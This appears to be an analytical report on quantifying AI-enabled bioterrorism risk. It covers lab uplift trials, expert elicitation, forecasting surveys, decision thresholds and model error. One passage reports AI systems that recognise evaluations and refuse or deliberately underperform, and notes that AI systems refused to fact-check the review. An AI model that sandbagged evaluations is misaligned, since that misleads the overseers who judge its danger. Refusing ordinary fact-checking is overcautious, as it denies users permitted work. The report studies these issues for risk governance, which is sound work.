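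A standard calculation from the trial's nine successes puts the difference between the groups between 10 percentage points worse with AI and 7 points better, so Righetti's assumed 10-point gain looks unlikely for mid-2025 systems. This is compatible with a ratio of 2.6 if the true success rate without AI is lower than 6.6%. For example, a rise from 4% to 10.4% is a gain of 6.4 points.

Whether analysts use the ratio or the difference matters a great deal when they put the result into a risk model. If only the 1% starting figure for STEM graduates changes, Righetti's rounded parameters give:

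| Reading of the trial | STEM graduates who could do the laboratory work | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1% | 0.15% |
| Combined estimate, 1.32 times | 1.3% | 0.16% |
| Upper end of the ratio, 2.62 times | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| Upper end of the difference, 7 points | 8% | 0.37% |

Even in the second row, the added risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. In this risk model, a 3% improvement in STEM graduates' success rate would add as much risk as the limit allows, and no trial of 153 people could detect an effect that small. A company therefore can't cite the null result as proof that its system meets such a limit.

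### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Righetti, who helped run Hong and colleagues' trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that AI companies released four new frontier systems while it was running. Participants got access to some of these systems as they came out, but had GPT-5 for only about two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

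No one knows exactly how much a newer system would change the trial's result. The VCT score of Anthropic's best system rose from 43% to 58% in about a year, but the trial showed that a high-scoring system may not help a novice much. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier systems.

An old null result is still useful as a measure of what people can do without AI. Experts had disagreed widely about this, and forecasters expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with only the internet, almost twice the actual figure. A new trial still needs its own control group, but its designers can now estimate much more accurately how many participants to recruit.

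### From test results to real attacks

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner formerly worked at Signature Science, which helped develop some of Anthropic's tests.

Risk need not rise in proportion to uplift, partly because it also depends on who the attackers are and how many there are. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a trial with only a doubling in the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Similarly, with Righetti's parameters, multiplying laboratory success by five for everyone except biology PhDs multiplies the yearly chance of an epidemic by 1.9, because PhDs account for most of the risk without AI. The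 two results aren't fully independent, since Righetti drew partly on an earlier survey by the same institute.

Participants also differ from attackers in ways that can make a trial underestimate or overestimate the risk. Those in Hong and colleagues' trial had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four full-time weeks, and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could spend a year on the work and recruit a friend who knows biology. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and could do the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything without being noticed and make every step work together.

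An AI system can also distort the results if it recognises a test and refuses to help or gives worse answers than it could, making it appear less dangerous than it is. Developers try to avoid refusals by testing versions without safeguards, but even such a version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic thought this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also looked for deliberate underperformance and experimented with suppressing the system's internal signs that it had recognised a test. A trial's confidence interval doesn't account for this error, and recruiting more people wouldn't correct it, because everyone in the AI group would get the same weakened help.

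Testing a model without its safeguards overstates how much it would help attackers, because most of them would have to use the released version. The size of this error depends on how well the safeguards work. Turner tried to use AI systems to check the facts in the review, and nearly all of them refused at some point because of the subject. But in Zhang's study, 90% of participants had little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

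### Is this the only direct evidence?

Supporters of uplift trials can reply that every other method has worse problems. A randomised trial measures the difference AI makes by comparing similar people with and without it. Hong and colleagues' result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had tried to predict it, and some lowered their risk estimates. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one widely used biology benchmark.

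This is a good argument for running more trials. They are the only source of direct evidence of how AI changes what people can do in a laboratory, but laboratory ability is only one factor in the risk. A developer can replace its guess for laboratory success with a trial result, and should then widen the range around that result to allow for newer systems, more persistent attackers and possible underperformance.

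Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests for systems released in between. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, the company could tighten the safeguards on a system already in use. That wouldn't work for a system with open weights, because the company can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

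## Getting usable probabilities from experts

Laboratory trials can't show how many people would attempt an attack or how far a released pathogen would spread, so a developer has to get those estimates from experts. Booker writes in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that experts may be the only source of information on nuclear deterrence for long periods, and the same is true of deliberate epidemics.

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. It makes careless answers less likely and leaves a record of questions, answers and reasons that other people can check, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has.

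### Running a panel

The organiser needs a panel with several kinds of knowledge. A virologist can judge whether a novice would complete the laboratory work but may know nothing about how many people want to start an epidemic. Specialists may also have entered their field because the danger worried them, so many organisers add superforecasters, who have no special knowledge of the subject.

The question has to specify the event, its size, the place, the dates and how the answer will be settled. Even a careful question can miss what people care about. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.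 The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

People may never agree on the cause of an epidemic. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest on threats to humanity, dealt with this by weighting possible leaks by their probability, as Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Forecasters estimated the expected number of laboratory leaks that would kill at least 1,000 people. If a panel later gave an outbreak a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of a leak.

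Experts should give a range as well as a best guess, because 0.3% alone could mean "between 0.2% and 0.4%" or "somewhere below 5%". For rare events, the response form should also accept odds such as 1 in 10,000, because experts limited to whole percentages have to choose between zero and 1%.

Most organisers collect the first estimates privately, so that a senior member can't set the figure for everyone, and then let the experts see one another's reasons and revise. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Sharing reasons can be dangerous in biology, since a good argument for a high estimate might describe a workable attack. The organisers of the XPT therefore kept their questions about the worst epidemics out of the main tournament and collected those answers without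 written reasons.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a newer protocol built around a discussion. Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well.

| Step | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Experts who don't know who gave which answer | A varied group whose members talk to one another | Experts who agree to take a test |
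| Answers | Usually an estimate with written reasons | Lowest, highest and best estimate | A middle estimate and a 90% range |
| Sharing reasons | A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and experts revise over several rounds | One guided discussion, then a second private estimate | Not required |
| Combining | Usually the median | Usually a plain average | An average weighted by test results |

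Delphi keeps experts anonymous so that their reputations don't affect the argument, but this also prevents them from questioning one another directly. In an IDEA discussion, experts can discover a misunderstanding in minutes, though a confident speaker can also sway the group. Delphi is also slow. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assessment of five power plants required several hundred experts and took several years.

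In Cooke's method, experts answer test questions to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. If an expert's 90% ranges are accurate, about 18 of 20 true values should fall inside them, with one below and one above. The organiser calculates how likely the expert's pattern of hits and misses would be if the stated ranges were right. An expert with 16 true values inside, split evenly around the middle estimates, and two below and two above scores about 0.62. An expert with 12 inside, split the same way, and four below and four above scores 0.006. The organiser weights each expert by this score multiplied by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't score well by answering "between 0 and 100%" every time. If these two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 100 times the weight of the second.

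Testing experts works well if the test questions resemble the real one. For a deliberate epidemic, the organiser could ask about laboratory trials or reported plots, but experts who answer those questions well may not be good at estimating a probability that nobody has been able to check.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included think-tank researchers and heads of university laboratories. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

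Each participant estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown that capability.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
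| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar.

The safeguards in the last row remove about nine tenths of the increase, but no single developer could provide them all. Participants were asked to assume that the most capable models did not have open weights, that companies protected these models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 for epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths becomes 1 in a million for those with at least 100,000, and the remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points is 1,000 times that lower limit.

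Most participants in the survey, which TIME dates to between December 2024 and February 2025, thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists. TIME reported that human-caused pandemics could therefore be five times more likely than a year before.

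That follows only if the experts would stand by their earlier answers. Experts who learn that AI has passed a test years early can conclude that the danger has grown, or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought. A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that many drew the second conclusion or hadn't taken in the news. It began after August 2025, when o3's result had been public for months, yet its 77 participants still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The comparison isn't exact, because they were a different group and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, a developer would have raised its estimate fivefold by relying on the conditional answer, but left it unchanged by asking again.

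The later survey also defined "human-caused" to include laboratory accidents, so a developer has to decide how much of the 0.3% to attribute to accidents before using the figure in a calculation about terrorism.

### The gap between biorisk experts and superforecasters

Agreement between the two groups in 2025 was a change from the XPT, where 89 superforecasters and 80 experts had tried to persuade one another. Fourteen of those experts specialised in biological risk. The median forecasts after the tournament, for the period to 2100, were:

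| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| A natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.85% |
| A natural pathogen causes human extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Only seven biorisk experts answered this last survey, so each median is one person's answer. The fourteen who started it included eight graduate students, and the organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with human extinction. Williams warns against treating the participants as representative of the field.

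The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected terrorists or other non-state groups to carry out two attacks by 2050 that each kill at least 1,000 people, while the superforecasters expected one. But the experts' median forecast for attacks killing at least 100,000 was zero, for both government and non-state attackers. The superforecasters expected 0.038 such attacks by non-state groups, or about 0.14% a year, which is close to Righetti's estimate for a lone attacker without advanced AI. An expert who expects no attack on that scale by 2050 needs some other reason to fear an engineered pathogen that kills hundreds of millions by 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other causes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their answers.

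Much of the disagreement in the tournament was about which past events to count. Some forecasters wanted to include failed attempts and suspected uses of biological weapons. Most counted only events that would have met the question's criteria, so their base rate for most types of attack was zero.

### Testing forecasts of rare events

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were soon settled, such as whether a government would fall within a year. Nobody can check a yearly epidemic risk of 0.3% that way, because it would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one.

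Organisers can still test people on nearby questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had been settled by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups did no better than a rule that nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term dangers, so it can't show whether the 0.01% or the 1% estimate for extinction is more believable. Both groups badly underestimated AI. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

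Cyber forecasters will get much faster feedback, because every year the FBI publishes the total cybercrime losses reported to it. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that these losses would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly.

The closest thing to a test question in biology is the randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Before the results were known, the institute's 77 participants predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

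| Group | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

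An organiser could use these results to give more weight to accurate participants, much as Cooke's method does. The institute identified the 15 most accurate participants, whose median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. Using only their answers would have lowered the estimate by 40%. That change is small compared with the disagreement within the whole group, where a quarter of participants answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more.

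### The 2005 Lugar survey

An older set of forecasts can now be checked because the periods they covered have ended. In 2004 and 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. For "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", the median answer was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. The averages were 19.7% and 32.6% (Lugar, 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

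Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) note in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that by 2024 none of the biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attacks in Lugar's survey had happened. This is only weak evidence that the experts in general were alarmist. If the ten-year risk of a biological attack was 20%, there was an 80% chance of a decade without one. If the risk was 2%, that chance was 98%, only about 1.2 times as high. Lugar put the combined ten-year risk of all four kinds of attack at no more than 70%, which leaves at least a 30% chance of none. The absence of attacks is, however, strong evidence against the estimates of the four respondents who put the risk of a biological attack at 97% or more.

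The survey also had faults that a structured procedure would have reduced. Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued and didn't define "major" or "numerous", so respondents may have disagreed about whether another attack like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, would count. More than 30% put the ten-year risk of a radiological attack between 50% and 60%, and some of them probably used "fifty-fifty" to mean that they didn't know.

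Lugar stated that his survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it left out the warning. In an appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote a blog post that turned the probabilities into a "30 to 40 percent increase" in the likelihood of attacks. They also quote a 2005 *Wall Street Journal* article, which argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because doing so makes their expertise more valuable. Experts do have that incentive, but we can't infer from it how large their error is, and the XPT's forecasts of AI progress show that less alarmed people can be wrong too.

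### Anchoring and shared sources

People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Righetti's reviewers may have done this after reading his draft. In the institute's laboratory-trial survey, 65 participants answered again after learning the result and seeing one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Part of this change came from learning the trial's result, but part may have come from a wish not to stand out, and the two are hard to separate. An organiser should therefore collect first answers before showing any figure, and publish them alongside the final ones.

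Agreement also means less when experts rely on the same evidence. If n experts' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. For 46 experts, that is about two if the correlation is 0.5 and fewer than five if it is 0.2. Nobody knows the true correlation for biological risk, but the field is small and its members read the same few studies.

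Separate estimates can also share sources. Righetti helped write the 2025 survey study and used its answers in his own risk model, so a developer shouldn't count the study and the model as independent confirmation.

### How to combine the answers

Suppose nine experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 10%. The median is the middle answer. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by ten. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, which amounts to averaging orders of magnitude.

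| Tenth expert's answer | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.16% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 5.09% |

If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the expected harm is 1,090 deaths a year using the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities and 100 using the median. The mean is higher because of the tenth expert's 10%. A limit between these figures would forbid a release under the mean but allow it under the median.

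The median limits the influence of someone who misread the question or wanted to make a point. On the XPT's settled questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median also discards the warning of the one person in ten who might know about a danger the others missed, and the XPT's settled questions didn't involve that situation.

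When people disagree about rare events, their estimates usually differ by factors of ten, and the geometric mean treats 0.01% and 1% as equally far from 0.1%. If experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is a good estimate of the true figure. But a single answer of zero makes the result zero, and three respondents to Lugar's survey gave zero for a biological attack within five years.

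The argument for the arithmetic mean is based on expected harm. If each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 10%, and that possibility accounts for most of the expected deaths. It should therefore count even if the other nine experts give much lower estimates. The drawback is that one careless expert can determine the answer.

The arithmetic mean is the better starting point for a limit on expected harm, provided the organiser finds out why the tenth expert disagrees. The organiser can then reweight the experts as evidence arrives. If the risk stays constant and ten years pass without an epidemic, the tenth expert's estimate deserves less weight, and the weighted average falls from 1.09% to about 0.47%. The organiser should choose how to combine the answers before seeing them, and publish every answer so that readers can apply a different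 rule.

### Language models as panel members

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts, which would cut the cost and the months of waiting. Each panel consists of five copies of the same model, each instructed to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Another copy acts as the mediator and summarises the arguments between rounds.

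To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three sets of cybersecurity tasks on which other researchers had already measured AI systems. They hid one system's success rate and had a panel estimate it from the rest. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. The correlation between the panels' estimates and the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and tasks, the correlation fell to 0.30 or below, so the panels were using knowledge about the systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

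These results are impressive, but the panels answered only once, without discussion, so the test is weak evidence about the Delphi part of the method. Their ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. In the one on how much AI would help someone write malware, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one group of experts by 5 percentage points on average, while two groups of human experts differed from each other by almost 17. In the ransomware study by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the panels' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of the number of attackers and attempts diverged.

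The ransomware study also showed how much wording matters. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the size of the payment when a victim does pay, but four of the five members of each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. Finding and fixing such a mistake with human experts could have meant reconvening the panel.

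None of the tests involved biology. In cybersecurity, the models had a table of measured results with one number missing, and no such table exists for deliberate epidemics. Their answers were weakest on the number of attackers and attempts, the factors that matter most and have the least evidence in biology. Five copies of one model also aren't five independent experts, so their agreement after discussion may only reflect that model's initial estimate. Discussion cut the differences between specialists played by the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but barely reduced the differences between models, which stayed above 4.

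A developer could still use such panels to find ambiguous questions before human experts see them, or to check which estimates change when new evidence arrives. In biology, researchers could test the panels by asking models trained before a laboratory trial was published to predict its results, then comparing the models' errors with those of the virologists and superforecasters.

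## Turning uncertain estimates into a threshold

After consulting insurers, historians, testers and a panel of experts, a developer has several estimates that measure different things. For a mass-casualty biological attack, they compare as follows:

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Typical error | Can it set a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Average yearly losses and the chance of very large ones | Claims, or simulated disasters with an assumed frequency | Leaves out harm that nobody insured | No. It can inform one for common cyber losses, and says little about epidemics |
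| Rare-event statistics | An upper bound on how often the harm has happened | A count of events and the years observed | The answer depends on the starting assumptions, and the past had no capable AI | No. It can rule out very high estimates |
| Red-teaming and trials | How much the system helps people with a task | Testers and, for trials, a control group | Too few participants, who differ from real attackers | No. The results can serve as a trigger |
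| Expert judgment | Anything, including the number of attackers | Informed people and a precise question | Experts share sources, and nobody can check their answers | No. It informs one where other evidence is missing |
| Risk model | Total added risk, by combining the other four | A value and a range for every step | Missing routes, and steps that depend on one another | No. It turns a limit into a trigger |

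Setting the limit remains a value judgment that no method can make. The risk model connects the other methods. Murray and colleagues point out that it can also reveal dangers that separate tests miss, such as two capabilities that are dangerous only in combination.

All five methods work only for harms that somebody has thought of, and nobody has a list of AI harms comparable to the one drug regulators can draw up in advance. Regulators can list most of the relevant harms, as Carpenter and colleagues note, because doctors already know what problems such as drug-induced liver damage look like.

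### From a limit to a trigger

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator allows an AI system to add at most 1,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without the imagined system and 14,000 with it, so the system adds 12,000. Safeguards would have to prevent 11,000 of these, or about 92%, to meet the limit.

The percentage of added deaths that safeguards must prevent depends heavily on whose estimate the regulator uses. The upper end of Righetti's range is 305,000 deaths a year with the system, nearly all of them caused by it, so safeguards would have to prevent about 99.7% of the added deaths. Among the six subject experts who reviewed the risk model, the median estimate rose only from 5,000 deaths a year without the system to 7,000 with it, so preventing half of the added deaths would be enough.

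A 92% cut in risk is also much harder to achieve than a 92% refusal rate. If each dangerous request has an independent 8% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries ten times has a 57% chance of getting at least one answer. Even the combined safeguards in the 2025 survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues removed only about 89% of the increase, which would leave about 1,300 deaths a year here, slightly over the limit.

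The regulator may also want the 1,000-death limit to cover every kind of biological attack. Murray and colleagues therefore have analysts work out what share of a general limit belongs to the modelled scenario. If lone attackers get half, or 500 deaths, safeguards must remove 96%.

The developer still needs a trigger that shows which systems require these safeguards. Suppose added risk rises in proportion to the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work. In Righetti's scenario, that share rises from 1% to 11%, which adds 12,000 deaths. A limit of 1,000 added deaths then allows a rise of about 0.8 percentage points, to 1.8%.

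A trial needs about 3,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.8% at the usual 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had about 76 in each group and cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $84 million.

Showing that a system is within the limit can take even more people, because the whole confidence interval for the increase has to lie below 0.8 points. If the system has no effect, a trial with about 2,400 people per group has an 80% chance of showing this. If the system raises the share to 1.4%, which is half the increase the limit allows, the trial needs about 11,600 people per group for the same chance.

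The assumption that risk is proportional to graduates' success is rough, because Righetti's figure of 12,000 also includes better results for other groups and more attempts. If only the graduates' success changed, the limit would allow a rise to about 3.4%, which a trial with about 580 people per group could detect. But this limit is very lenient. The earlier illustrative limit, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1,000 people, comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year, and no affordable trial could show that a system meets it.

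The trigger therefore cannot depend on a trial ruling out the rise. It could instead use an intermediate laboratory task that about half of novices can already complete. A trial with 90 people per group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 50% to 70%. Before the trial, experts would have to judge what such a rise implies for the full task, and the developer would have to write that judgment down.

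The developer can also choose how large a difference between the groups to use as the trigger. With 90 people per group, a difference has to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. With the trigger there, the trial misses a true 20-point effect about 22% of the time and raises a false alarm in 2.5% of trials of a harmless system. With the trigger at 10 points, it misses the effect 8% of the time, but false alarms rise to 9%. The lower trigger is better when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, even though a 10-point difference isn't statistically significant.

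The trigger could then read, for example: "The developer must add safeguards if novices with the system complete the intermediate task at least 10 percentage points more often than novices without it, or if expert red-teamers judge that it could guide a science graduate through the complete work." A developer can test both conditions in weeks, but a system that meets neither could still exceed the limit.

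### Decision rules

The regulator also has to say which part of an uncertain estimate counts against the limit. Different rules require different safeguards in the example:

| Rule | Added deaths per year | Safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the median | 12,000 | 92% |
| Act on the mean | About 50,000 | 98% |
| Act on the 95th percentile | About 303,000 | 99.7% |
| Require proof of safety | Up to 303,000, unless evidence rules it out | 99.7%, shown by tests |
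| Weigh a false alarm against a miss | About 50,000 | Depends on what the safeguards cost |

The 12,000 figure comes from medians, and the means are probably about four times as high, as calculated earlier. The mean is the consistent choice for a limit on expected harm, but it depends on the worst few per cent of outcomes, which analysts know least about.

Acting on a high percentile of a risk estimate gives some protection if the central estimate is too low. It also makes the rule stricter for developers whose estimates are more uncertain. This gives them a reason to collect more evidence, but also a reason to report a range that is too narrow. Choosing the 95th percentile over the 90th or 99th is arbitrary, and the rule ignores how bad the outcomes beyond that percentile are.

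Under a rule that requires proof of safety, a system stays restricted until the developer shows that it adds fewer than 1,000 deaths a year, so the developer gains nothing by leaving the risk unstudied. To show that safeguards let through fewer than 0.33% of attacks, testers would have to make about 900 independent attempts without a success, by the rule of three. This assumes that the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. Requiring proof can also block harmless systems for years, because even a system with no effect needs a trial with thousands of participants to clear it.

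The last rule compares the cost of two mistakes. A false alarm means paying for safeguards that weren't needed, and a miss means allowing harm that safeguards would have prevented. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between these errors as one of the main value judgments in setting a threshold. The basic calculation is short:

Add the safeguards if p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the system is dangerous, L is the value of the harm the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C is their cost, including lost benefits to users. Suppose basic safeguards cost $1 billion a year and remove 92% of the added risk. If Righetti's estimate is right, they would prevent 11,000 deaths, which is worth $110 billion at $10 million per life. The safeguards are worth buying even if there is only a 1% chance that the estimate is right and a 99% chance that the system adds no risk.

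Suppose stricter safeguards, which limit the system to vetted customers, cost another $20 billion a year and raise the reduction to 99.7%. If the system adds 12,000 deaths, the median estimate, they prevent about 960 more deaths, worth $9.6 billion. If it adds 50,000, the mean estimate, they prevent about 4,000 more, worth $40 billion. The stricter safeguards are therefore worth their cost if the developer uses the mean, but not if it uses the median.

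All these rules would require at least the basic safeguards, because even the lower ends of Righetti's two ranges, 146 deaths without the system and 1,200 with it, differ by slightly more than the limit. The remaining dispute is about whether to add the stricter safeguards.

The mean is a sensible default, and the cost comparison can then show whether to do more than the limit requires. Requiring proof of safety makes more sense for open weights, because the developer can't take them back.

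### When more evidence is worth paying for

More evidence is useful only if it could change a decision. In the example, nobody doubts that the system needs some safeguards, so a study of that question would waste money, but a study that could show whether the stricter safeguards are necessary might be very valuable.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that the system adds 5,000 deaths a year and a 25% chance that it adds 185,000, for an average of 50,000. The stricter safeguards would prevent $4 billion of harm a year in the first case and $148 billion in the second. Their average benefit is $40 billion a year and they cost $20 billion, so without more evidence the developer should add them. If a perfect study showed that the first case was true, the developer could drop the safeguards and save a net $16 billion a year. There is a 75% chance of that, so the study is worth up to $12 billion a year.

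Real studies make mistakes, and one that wrongly clears the dangerous system causes a net loss of $128 billion a year. If a study correctly clears the safer system 80% of the time and wrongly clears the dangerous one 20% of the time, its average value falls to $3.2 billion. If that second rate rises to 30%, the study is worth nothing, even if it is free.

Murray and colleagues suggest two ways to decide what to study. Analysts can identify which uncertain factor most raises the upper end of the estimate, or which disagreement between experts changes the result most. In Righetti's baseline estimate, most of the uncertainty comes from how many biology PhDs would attempt an attack and how many people the worst epidemics would kill. A large laboratory trial costing $84 million would narrow neither uncertainty, so it could leave the choice of safeguards almost unchanged.

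Waiting six months for a study also has drawbacks. If the developer releases the system with basic safeguards in the meantime, the public bears the extra risk. If it holds the system back, users go without the benefits.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A developer that has added strong safeguards may calculate that the remaining risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a figure can be misleading. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

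P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a report's calculated risk of catastrophe is 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then 1 in a million, or 1,000 times the reported risk, so the total depends almost entirely on the reader's two guesses.

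A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide errors into three kinds:

- In a **theory** error, the background science is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
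- In a **model** error, the science is right but the analyst leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.
- In a **calculation** error, someone makes a mistake in the arithmetic or the code. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

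The formula has been applied to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk from a US collider below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

That analysis had a flaw. It took the survival of planets and stars as evidence that similar natural collisions are harmless, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw doesn't always mean that the danger was greater.

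For the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, Ord and colleagues also used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the second term had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety analysis spoke of odds below 1 in 10^40. Probably no human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

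An error could also mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but point out that when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Their point applies much less to Righetti's estimate of about 1% a year for a system without safeguards, because that estimate could easily be too high or too low.

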